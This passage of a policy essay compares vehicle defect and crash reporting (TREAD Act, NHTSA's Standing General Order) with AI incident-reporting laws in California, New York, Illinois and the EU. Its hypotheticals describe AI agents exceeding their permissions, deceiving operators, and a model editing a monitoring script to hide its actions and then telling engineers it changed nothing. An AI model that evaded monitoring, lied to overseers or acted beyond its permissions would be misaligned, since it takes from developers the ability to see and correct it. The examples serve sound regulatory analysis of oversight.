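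The light-vehicle rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002) also requires each report to include production figures by make, model and model year. The regulator can use these figures to turn counts into rates. Drug regulators lack such a denominator when they calculate a proportional reporting ratio. However, production figures include vehicles and tyres that have left the road and can no longer fail. Fewer than half of the tyres in the Firestone recall were still in use, so a claims rate based on production would have been less than half the rate among tyres on the road.

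The first quarterly reporting period began in April 2003. NHTSA also required a one-time report, due by 15 January 2004, of past production, warranty claims and field reports. Without these earlier figures, the new counts would have been hard to interpret.

The schedule is slow. In 2004, NHTSA extended the reporting deadline from 30 days after the end of each quarter to 60, so a complaint that arrives on 1 January need not reach the agency until 30 May. Copies of field reports from sources other than dealers are due 15 days later.

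Outsiders see only part of the data. NHTSA's reporting instructions promise confidential treatment for warranty claims, field reports, consumer complaints and production numbers other than those for light vehicles. Confidentiality may make companies less resistant to reporting, but it means few people can check the agency's work. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, anticipated this problem at the House hearing. He said the data should go either to an independent body or to NHTSA with access for outside watchdogs, a view that Boyden's unanswered e-mail supports.

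### How a fault could stand out before a crash

The following figures are constructed. A company builds 40,000 cars of a new model each quarter and receives these warranty claims:

| Quarter | Cars built so far | Brake claims | Brake claims per 10,000 cars | Steering claims | Steering claims per 10,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 48 | 12 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 96 | 12 | 44 | 5.5 |
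| 3 | 120,000 | 150 | 12.5 | 144 | 12 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 192 | 12 | 400 | 25 |

Nobody has crashed. Brake claims have quadrupled over the year, but so has the number of cars, and the rate has hardly moved. Steering claims have risen twentyfold. Suppose that similar cars of the same age from other makers have 5 steering claims per 10,000 in every quarter. At that rate the company should have received about 60 steering claims in the third quarter, and it received 144. If claims arrive independently, a count that averages $E$ will typically vary by about $\sqrt{E}$, so an analyst can measure the surprise as

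$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - E}{\sqrt{E}} = \frac{144 - 60}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 10.8$$

Values above 3 rarely occur by chance. The second quarter's value is only 0.6, so the problem becomes visible in the third. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an instruction to dealers to replace a noisy part, but the analyst now has a reason to ask the company.

Comparing tyres of the same age is important, and Firestone and NHTSA disagreed about it. Firestone argued that the tyres it had not recalled had a much better claims record than the recalled ones. NHTSA replied that the unrecalled tyres were newer and had had less time to crack. When it compared tyres from the same factory after the same time in service, the trends were similar. In October 2001 it made an initial decision that many of the unrecalled tyres were defective too.

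Comparing companies revealed even more. Among tyres made between 1995 and 1997, one recalled Firestone model had 700.5 tread separation claims per million, while the Goodyear tyre fitted to many Explorers had 1.2. NHTSA could make this comparison because it had obtained competitors' data during its investigation. If Firestone's engineers had looked only at their own claims, they could have mistaken a few hundred failures among millions of tyres for the normal rate.

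Data of this kind had prompted action before the quarterly system existed. In September 2000 another tyre maker, Continental, agreed to replace 160,000 tyres, mostly on Lincoln Navigators, because warranty and claims data showed that 62 had lost pieces of tread. The Los Angeles Times said there were no reports of drivers losing control. A Ford executive told the House that preliminary talks with Continental about an early warning system had helped the companies act quickly. This is the best evidence in the Firestone record that warranty data can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, though the companies were then under exceptional public pressure.

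NHTSA also opened an investigation into a different Continental tyre because its rate of 124 claims per million far exceeded that of any other tyre on a congressional committee's list. Modern Tire Dealer's *NHTSA opens investigation into one size of Continental's General Ameri\*550AS* quotes the agency's caution that claims rates alone do not settle whether a tyre is defective. By the time the investigation opened, however, the claims already included seven crashes and 17 injuries.

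### The defect report

A separate duty applies once the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect is related to safety. Under the federal regulation *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, the manufacturer must then report the defect within five working days. If the company in the example decides on a Monday that its steering is unsafe, the report is due the following Monday, though some of the details can be sent later. The manufacturer must also notify owners and provide a remedy, so a defect determination can be very expensive.

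Early warning reports contain the data that might lead to such a decision. In the example, the company would have to send NHTSA its third-quarter steering claims by 29 November. If it did not decide that it had a defect until the following March, NHTSA would have had the figures for more than three months and could have begun its own inquiry. Without the quarterly data, NHTSA would have had to rely on complaints from the public or on the company's willingness to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

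The data can also help to prove a defect. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, which NHTSA cites as the leading authority, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures" in normal operation. The government does not have to identify the engineering fault. Whether the number is significant depends on factors such as the failure rate, the rates for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. A similar standard would suit AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model behaves in a particular way but can count how often it does.

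### The case for sending routine data about AI

The main proposals for AI reporting draw on medicine, so applying the vehicle model to AI is largely inference. The vehicle model's greatest attraction is that a company need not first admit to a flaw. A duty to report defects is weak when a company sincerely believes it has none. In July 2001, almost a year after its recall, Firestone was still asserting that tread separation was not a defect.

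In the hypothetical case of the agent that exceeded its permissions, managers judged a rate of 0.6% to be a serious flaw. They could as easily have found it acceptable, just as Firestone's staff were satisfied with tyres that had begun to separate. Under a routine duty that covered test results, the company would include the figure in its next quarterly report whatever its managers decided. Every other developer would report similar figures, so the report would look less like an admission of fault and the company's lawyers would have less reason to delay it.

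A regulator with data from several companies can also detect a problem too small for any one of them to notice. Suppose five developers each expect their monitors to flag 3 cases of deception in 100,000 sessions, and each finds 6 in the same quarter. Chance alone would give a single developer 6 or more about one time in 12, so each could reasonably ignore the increase. The regulator would see 30 cases where it expected 15, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 2,400 quarters. It might then discover that all five had adopted the same training method or bought data from the same supplier. The calculation assumes that the developers define and detect deception in the same way, which they currently do not.

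Regulators would also learn of dangerous behaviour found abroad. If a developer withdrew an agent in Japan because it had deceived its operators, a duty like the TREAD Act's for foreign campaigns would require the developer to tell the American regulator within days. No treaty would be necessary, because each country can impose the duty on companies that sell there. The case for this duty is stronger for AI than for tyres, because a developer often supplies the same model everywhere, whereas Firestone could blame its failures abroad on heat and local driving habits. Languages and uses still differ, so a finding in one country would not always apply in another.

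### What developers could report

No one has settled what the AI equivalent of a warranty claim would be. The vehicle categories suggest some possibilities:

| Vehicle makers' data | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Production, by model and model year | Tasks or conversations handled, by model version |
| Warranty claims, by component | Behaviour that monitors flag, by type, such as deception or exceeding permissions |
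| Consumer complaints | User complaints, by the same types |
| Property damage claims | Claims for lost data or money |
| Field reports | Accounts of failures from engineers and business customers |
| Notices to dealers and owners | Notices of new restrictions, or of rollbacks, in which a developer returns to an earlier version |

Rollbacks deserve particular attention because, like service campaigns, they show that a company thought a problem was worth fixing. They are hard to disguise because customers notice when a model changes. But a developer may roll back a model for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost, so it would need to report the reason.

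Test failures have no counterpart in the table because Part 579's categories cover evidence from products in use, not a company's laboratory tests. In 1996, for example, eight of 18 new Firestone tyres failed a high-speed test. Firestone said the failure was in the sidewall, had nothing to do with tread separation and had since been corrected. The Los Angeles Times reported that the result became known only when congressional investigators obtained the company's documents. The quarterly categories would not have required Firestone to report it to NHTSA. A test may be the only evidence for a propensity finding, so an AI version of the law would have to cover test results as well.

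Representative Billy Tauzin, who led the House investigation, saw this limit before the TREAD Act existed. He objected that Congress was still discussing "a system that depends upon people getting hurt" and asked for better testing before sale. Warranty claims partly meet his objection, because a part can wear out without injuring anyone. AI developers could meet it more fully by including counts of test failures in their routine reports. California already requires periodic summaries of some developers' risk assessments, but summaries are less useful for spotting trends than the same counts reported every quarter.

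Flagged behaviour is harder to measure than warranty claims. Customers make warranty claims when they want a repair, whereas the developer builds the monitor that raises flags and decides how sensitive to make it. If two models deceive users equally often, a monitor that catches 80% of cases will produce twice the rate of one that catches 40%. The more careful developer will look worse, and could improve its figures by using a worse monitor. A regulator could require developers to report how they screen sessions and how many they screen. It could also ask them to run the old and new monitors on the same sample whenever they make a change, so that better detection would not look like a decline in safety.

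Size thresholds would also need to change. Basing them on the number of vehicles makes sense for carmakers because a small one puts few people at risk. But a small AI developer might have few customers and still build a model capable of serious harm, and under a rule like Part 579 that developer would report only deaths.

The TREAD model also depends on a regulator that reads what it receives. NHTSA received State Farm's cases in 1998 but did not open an investigation, and it later missed General Motors' faulty ignition switches even though it had early warning data. The figures must also be complete, and NHTSA has penalised Honda and Fiat Chrysler for reporting failures. Even a diligent regulator with complete figures would learn of some AI problems late. If a monitor flagged the agent's behaviour on 10 January, a report on the vehicle schedule would be due on 30 May, 140 days later, and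 the developer might have replaced the model by then. Quarterly data could still reveal a tendency that grows from one version to the next, but a sudden and severe failure would need a faster report.

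## The automated driving model: report crashes quickly and verify later

NHTSA found its quarterly data too slow once cars began to drive themselves. On 29 June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which gave named companies one day to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The day began when a company heard of the crash, so it had to report even if it hadn't yet checked the facts. NHTSA has amended the order three times, and companies now have five days.

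### An order under existing powers

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Engineers class these systems as Levels 3 to 5 on a scale of automation. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. In 2021 consumers could already buy cars with Level 2 systems, while many vehicles with automated driving systems were still in test fleets.

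IndustryWeek's *US to Require Crash Reports for Driver-Assistance Autos* (2021) linked the order to "a series of troubling incidents" with driver assistance. NHTSA has no power to approve new vehicle technology before sale, as The Regulatory Review points out, so it has to learn about dangers from vehicles already on the road.

Early warning reports were a poor source for this purpose, for reasons given in NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which justifies the order to White House budget officials. The reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems. Companies had to report a death only if someone had made a claim or alleged a defect, and a firm that operated robotaxis without building them might have had nothing to report. The reports also arrived too late for NHTSA to pick out crashes that needed prompt investigation.

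NHTSA could fix this without a new statute because the existing vehicle safety law lets it require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) rests on that power. The agency still needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which reviews federal demands for information. NHTSA (2021) requested an emergency review on the day it issued the order and received a six-month approval the next day. Companies had to report any crash they learned of ten days or more after NHTSA served them with the order. By comparison, the first quarterly reporting period under the TREAD Act began almost two and a half years after the president signed the law.

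### One crash under the current order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. Suppose a prototype robotaxi is driving itself through a city with a safety driver on board. The safety driver takes the wheel, and 12 seconds later the car hits a cyclist, who is bruised but declines an ambulance. The car automatically alerts the company on Wednesday 2 September 2026.

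A crash counts if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it was off at the moment of impact. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the time a handover takes and for confusion about whether the person or the car is in control. Without it, a company could leave out any crash in which the system switched off just before impact. A crash also counts if someone tried to switch the system on within the window, even if the system rejected the attempt.

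The company must report within five calendar days if the crash led to any of the following:

- A death.
- A journey to hospital for treatment.
- A blow to a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.
- The deployment of an air bag.
- The towing of a vehicle, if the car had an automated driving system rather than Level 2 assistance.

Hitting the cyclist is enough to require a report. It is due by Monday 7 September, even though that is a public holiday, because the order extends its other deadlines for weekends and holidays but not this one. The company would have had the same duty if the car had swerved without touching the cyclist and allegedly caused a van to hit her.

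On 20 September the cyclist's lawyer writes that the cyclist has a broken wrist. The alleged injury is now more severe, so the company must send an updated report by 15 October, the fifteenth of the following month. New information requires an update only if it affects one of nine fields on the form, which include the severity of the injury, whether the system was engaged and the narrative of the crash. Unlike a drug maker, the company does not have to seek out missing facts.

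Lesser crashes have a slower timetable, and only automated driving systems are subject to it:

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, blow to a vulnerable road user, or air bag | Five days | Five days |
| Towing | Five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |
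| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

The $1,000 test therefore exempts very little. It is meant to exclude minor collisions in which someone else drives into a stationary robotaxi. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked van, the crash must still appear in a monthly report, however small the scratch, because the robotaxi hit the van.

NHTSA's order covers the car in the example even though it is a prototype, and would do so with or without a safety driver. NHTSA was concerned that companies were testing new technology on public roads, where a failure can hurt people who never agreed to take part. If the order had covered only finished products, a company could have avoided it by continuing to call its fleet experimental. Crashes on a private test track are exempt because the order applies only to publicly accessible roads. The same distinction could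 be useful for AI, since an unreleased model with access to live systems resembles a prototype in traffic, while a model in a sealed test environment resembles one on the track.

### Why an unverified allegation counts

The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which the order defines as information from any source and in any form. Test reports, news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits all qualify. The information only has to allege facts that would make the crash reportable, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". If the robotaxi had failed to send its alert and an employee had first heard of the crash from a reporter, the five days would have started then.

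*Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's public notice about the order, explains that the agency wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh. Some commenters had asked for independent verification, but NHTSA refused because this would delay the reports. As with drug reports, waiting for proof would also let the company decide when its reporting deadline starts to run.

Because companies report crashes quickly, some first reports will be incomplete or wrong. NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this. A car may signal that an air bag has inflated without indicating whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA treats each report as a reason to ask questions, and it can inspect the vehicle and the crash site or demand further information from the company.

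Even this broad definition does not help if no information reaches the company. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, by the consumer testing and advocacy organisation Consumer Reports, cites two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when federal crash investigators contacted it. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data collection programme to transmit information about crashes. Consumer Reports proposed that a company able to receive data from its vehicles should have a duty to find and report crashes.

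NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only the vehicle's own data. This doesn't answer the objection, since Ford had received no notice from any source. The proposal would suit AI particularly well. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can often keep records of what the model did, and should not be able to avoid reporting by leaving them unread. The proposal would work less well for models that customers download and run themselves.

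### What companies may keep confidential

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information. A company may ask it to withhold only three items as confidential business information:

- The name of the version of the automated system.
- Whether the car was within its "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which its maker designed the system to work, such as certain roads or weather.
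- The narrative, or written description, of the crash.

NHTSA can reject a confidentiality request, and a company that wants to withhold part of a narrative must mark the specific words. The agency reasoned that most of the other information is the kind already available from the police and public crash databases.

The list is short, but it includes much of what an outsider would need to understand why a crash happened. Consumer Reports objected most strongly to redacted narratives, arguing that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA sees the full text, so the redactions hinder outside scrutiny more than the agency's own oversight.

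Like NHTSA, an AI regulator could decide in advance which items may be kept secret. It could not rely on NHTSA's reason for making the rest public, because the police don't keep records of an AI company's test results. It might also have a better reason for secrecy in some cases, such as when a narrative explains how to make a model misbehave.

### From one day to five

The first version of the order was much stricter. Companies had one day to report any crash that involved a death, hospital treatment, a vulnerable road user, an air bag or a tow truck, and had to send an update on the tenth day. They had to report every other crash of an automated driving system monthly, however minor. If a company had nothing new to report in a month, it had to file a form confirming that.

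The reporting deadline changed in two steps. NHTSA decided in December 2021 to allow five days when a crash counted as serious only because a vehicle was towed or an air bag deployed (NHTSA, 2021). That change did not take effect until 15 May 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The one-day deadline for deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving vulnerable road users lasted until June 2025.

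NHTSA gave several reasons for abandoning it. Companies had to keep staff available at all hours, including weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Commenters said that haste led to inaccurate reports. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after especially noteworthy crashes, without waiting to file the form. The point about follow-up is persuasive, because a faster report doesn't help if nobody reads it for days. The direct contact is a weaker reason, because a company with something to hide is the least likely to call. When the carmakers' trade association later asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, NHTSA refused.

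The 2025 version also stopped requiring monthly forms from companies with nothing to report. If several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one now has to report a crash. Previously, the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator might all have reported it. NHTSA said duplicate reports had added little and sometimes confused its staff.

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the changes to it. It objected that companies no longer had to report Level 2 crashes in which the only serious result was a tow. More fundamentally, it said many companies had drastically underreported crashes, and that NHTSA had reduced the requirements without dealing with the problem.

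In late 2024 Reuters reported that advisers preparing for Donald Trump's second presidency wanted to repeal the order for demanding "excessive" data. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* adds that investigators had by then used the data to examine crashes involving six companies. It is hard to know how much of the 2025 revision came from experience and how much from political pressure to reduce regulation.

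### The burden of reporting and the plan for a regulation

In May 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA expected about 9,574 responses a year: 3,704 first reports of Level 2 crashes, 5,425 first reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, and the rest updates. It estimated that companies would spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying, down 39% from 31,319 under the previous version.

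NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours to prepare, half of it an engineer's time and the rest divided between two managers and a lawyer. That comes to roughly $250 a report, or $2.4 million a year for the whole industry. The agency estimates its own review time at about 15 minutes for most reports. It kept these estimates after the carmakers' association and the Texas transport department raised concerns. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small for companies that can afford to develop self-driving cars. A report on an AI model's behaviour would probably take longer to prepare, because it would have to describe the tests as well as the result.

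An order can be issued quickly, but it can also lapse more easily. The current version expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. The order also depends on OMB's approval, because companies need not answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. OMB last approved the order in March 2023, for three years, and in May 2026 NHTSA was seeking a "reinstatement" for another three years.

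NHTSA plans to write the order into its regulations (RIN 2127-AM63), but by late May 2026, five years after the original order, it had not published a proposed rule. The agency said it would reconsider the 30-second window during the rulemaking, and that the public might be able to comment on who should report and what they should report.

### The case for a similar order in AI

The order's clearest advantage is speed. AI models change faster than Congress usually legislates, but an agency that already had the power to demand reports could begin collecting them within weeks. NHTSA had this power under an existing safety law, and it treated driving software as vehicle equipment under that law. An AI regulator would need a similar power to copy NHTSA's method. Lawmakers could give it a general power to require safety reports and let it work out the details.

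Naming the companies also removes doubt about who must report. The first order went to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They included carmakers, chip designers such as Nvidia, start-ups and ride-hailing firms. Having only a few vehicles did not exempt a company. A comparable list for AI could include small developers of powerful models and businesses that build agents on other companies' models. But the regulator would have to keep the list up to date, because a new company would have no duty to report until the regulator added it.

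The criteria, such as whether an air bag inflated, leave little room for argument, and a company need not decide whether its software was to blame. NHTSA says it made its definition of a crash "broad and objective" so that companies would make fewer subjective judgements. An AI regulator could look for events that are similarly easy to recognise, such as an agent using a password that nobody had given it, or a company shutting down an agent because of its behaviour. Nobody would have to agree on whether the model had "intended" to deceive. Such a list would still miss harmful behaviour that left no obvious trace.

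NHTSA also changed its rules in light of the reports it received. After thousands of reports, it concluded that minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on, and it stopped collecting reports on some of them. An AI regulator would almost certainly choose some of its first criteria badly, so it would need to be able to correct them. But NHTSA took longer to correct its rules than to adopt them, and its decision of December 2021 took about 17 months to go into effect. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare reports from different years, which is one reason NHTSA gave for keeping the 30-second window unchanged.

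Wansley (2024), in *Regulating Driving Automation Safety*, describes NHTSA's approach as a bet that close monitoring and a credible threat of recalls will make developers put safety first. He proposes requiring all new vehicles to be able to send safety data, making crash reporting universal, and using recalls to restrict where an unsafe system can operate until its developer improves its code. The AI equivalent might be to bar an agent from handling payments until its developer corrects its tendency to exceed its permissions.

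In *The Road to Optimal Safety*, Fodouop (2023) argues that NHTSA could use the industry's data and simulation tools to improve its standards after each crash. A similar process could be easier with AI agents, because a developer can often rerun a failed task on a corrected model, and the regulator could add the task to a shared set of tests.

### Crashes rather than driving tendencies

The order requires companies to report crashes, but not dangerous driving tendencies. If a robotaxi habitually fails to stop for school buses, its maker has nothing to report under the order until the car crashes. The maker also doesn't have to report a simulation in which the car drives past the bus every time. NHTSA can investigate events that are not crashes if it learns of them in other ways, but in 2026 it declined to require companies to report near misses.

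The example is close to real events. Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reports that cars operated by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The company also recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. In July 2026 NHTSA was planning separate safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave. According to the federal regulatory agenda, which OMB publishes, the agency was looking for "behavioral competencies" that officials could assess with objective and repeatable tests. The requirements would address driving tendencies directly, but as a standard for vehicles to meet rather than a duty to report.

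A direct copy of the order would therefore miss most propensity findings. The company whose agent exceeded its permissions in tests would have nothing to report, because nobody was harmed. The order's definition of notice could still help if lawmakers attached it to a different trigger. If the rule covered credible signs that a model exceeds its permissions, the reporting period would start with the monitor's alert on day 0. The company would have to report by day 5, one day before its engineers confirmed the behaviour and 15 days before its managers judged it serious.

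## What AI laws already require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous events. Like NHTSA's crash order, these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The three American laws also require developers to report a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if no harm has followed. The EU law has no such requirement, but companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must keep an up-to-date description of each model's propensities.

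### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties.

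Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
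- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to two further conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

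The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, and much harm would still go unreported. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category. If an agent deleted all of a company's code, the incident would almost certainly not qualify either, because nobody was injured and the loss would fall far short of a billion dollars. The Act's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, under which property damage from stolen weights is enough.

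### The deception clause

The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, so it comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring an incident report on a propensity finding. Suppose a company uses its own model to maintain its internal software. The model edits a monitoring script so that its actions no longer appear in the logs, then tells the engineers it changed nothing.

The clause requires that the model use "deceptive techniques" against its developer, and this model did. The clause would not apply if the model had hidden its actions from a customer instead, or had exceeded its permissions openly. The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, as the edited script does. Lying about having finished a task would not meet this requirement.

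The behaviour must also occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit" it. Behaviour during the company's internal use counts, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved such use. The exclusion seems to cover only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. A test of programming skill is not designed to elicit deception, so if the model had tampered with the logs during such a test, the developer could still have to report it.

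The last condition, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", leaves the most to the developer's judgement. The Act lists evading a developer's control as one of three routes to catastrophe, so tampering with logs is clearly relevant. But the developer must also decide whether the behaviour makes an incident with more than 50 casualties, or a billion dollars of damage, materially more likely. One company could conclude that a single edited script on an unimportant system shows no such danger, while another could see that danger in any model that will hide its actions.

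The agent that exceeded its permissions in 12 of 2,000 test runs would not meet the definition, because nothing suggests that it deceived anyone. Even if it had deceived someone, the exclusion would apply if the tests were designed to provoke deception.

### Deadlines, summaries and penalties in California

A developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The Act does not define discovery, which leaves the developer some choice over when the 15 days start. Urgent drug reports are also due within 15 days, but that period starts when the company first receives the information, which is a much clearer starting point.

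If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This need not be the Office of Emergency Services. The rules for drug trials also set shorter deadlines for greater danger, and 24 hours is close to the one day that NHTSA originally allowed for reporting serious crashes. Unlike NHTSA's deadline, which applied to crashes that had already happened, California's depends on the risk of future harm.

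The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It need not include the model's version or how many times the behaviour occurred. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas drug makers must investigate and send follow-up reports.

Large developers have a second duty that could bring propensity findings to the state's attention. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Their published safety frameworks must describe how they manage such risks, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". If a company's assessment relied on tests in which the model evaded monitoring,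 its summary could mention them, even though those tests would not count as an incident.

The developer reports about as often as manufacturers do under the TREAD Act, which requires quarterly reports, but it sends a summary of its own conclusions rather than counts. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public. Amendments replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis.

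Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the results, when they release a new frontier model. The Act requires them to set thresholds for dangerous "capabilities" but does not mention propensities (what a model tends to do), so a company has some freedom in how much of its testing covers them.

Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to report, and the maximum is one million dollars per violation, down from ten million before the amendments. One million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with 500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they fail to.

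An employee may be able to disclose more than the company must report. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a danger to the Attorney General or a federal authority. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. An alarming test result could be enough, even if no incident has occurred.

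### New York narrowed its trigger

The first version of New York's law came closer to covering propensity findings. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that developers would have had to report an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. One example was a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user". An agent that repeatedly exceeded its permissions might have qualified if the behaviour suggested a risk of critical harm.

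New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the original trigger with California's four kinds of incident, including the same deception clause. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

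New York kept a shorter deadline than California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from whichever comes first, since the second starting point would otherwise add little. If an engineer sees convincing evidence on Monday morning, the report would then be due on Thursday morning, even if managers don't make a formal decision until Friday. But a company could argue that the word "or" lets it count from the later event. As in California, the developer has 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

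A reasonable belief is a lower standard than the determination required for a vehicle defect report, but a higher one than NHTSA's crash order sets, since an unverified allegation is enough under that order. None of the three older systems has a 72-hour deadline, though the EU's data protection law sets one for reporting breaches of personal data.

Reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and renew it at least every two years. They share the cost of running the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The list has some of the advantages of NHTSA's list of named companies, but developers have to come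 forward themselves. Operating without a current statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day.

The new office can also write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. This power resembles the general power NHTSA used to create its crash order. New York could try to use it to collect test results or counts of flagged behaviour without a new statute, but a developer might object that lawmakers deliberately removed the broader trigger.

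### Illinois added auditors

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same four kinds of incident and New York's penalties. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois left out New York's option of counting the 72 hours from a formal determination, so a company cannot argue that they begin only when its managers reach a conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies.

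The start date for incident reporting is less clear. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027 and publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2028, but the section on incidents contains no start date. The most likely date is 1 January 2027, when the statute takes effect according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat with tough new safety law* (2026). However, the article is weak authority on timing because it also says that audits begin on that date, while the Act sets 2028.

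Illinois's main addition is the annual audit. A large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section also requires the developer to send summaries of internal risk every three months. Incident reports fall under a different section, but an auditor might still notice a missing one, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it.

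### What the EU means by a serious incident

The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or control critical infrastructure. The European Commission (2025) confirmed in draft guidance on Article 73 that the two duties are distinct.

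Both concern a "serious incident", which Article 3 of the Act defines by its consequences. An AI system must malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- A person's death, or serious harm to someone's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

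A tendency seen only in tests has none of these results. Even the model that edited its own monitoring script would not have caused a serious incident if nothing further happened. However, the EU requires much less harm than the American threshold does, since a single death or serious injury is enough, as is serious property damage well below a billion dollars.

Article 55 requires general-purpose providers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The numbers appear in the voluntary Code of Practice, though a provider that doesn't sign it must still comply with Article 55. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) gives the range as two to 15 days, depending on severity:

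- Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.
- Ten days for a death.
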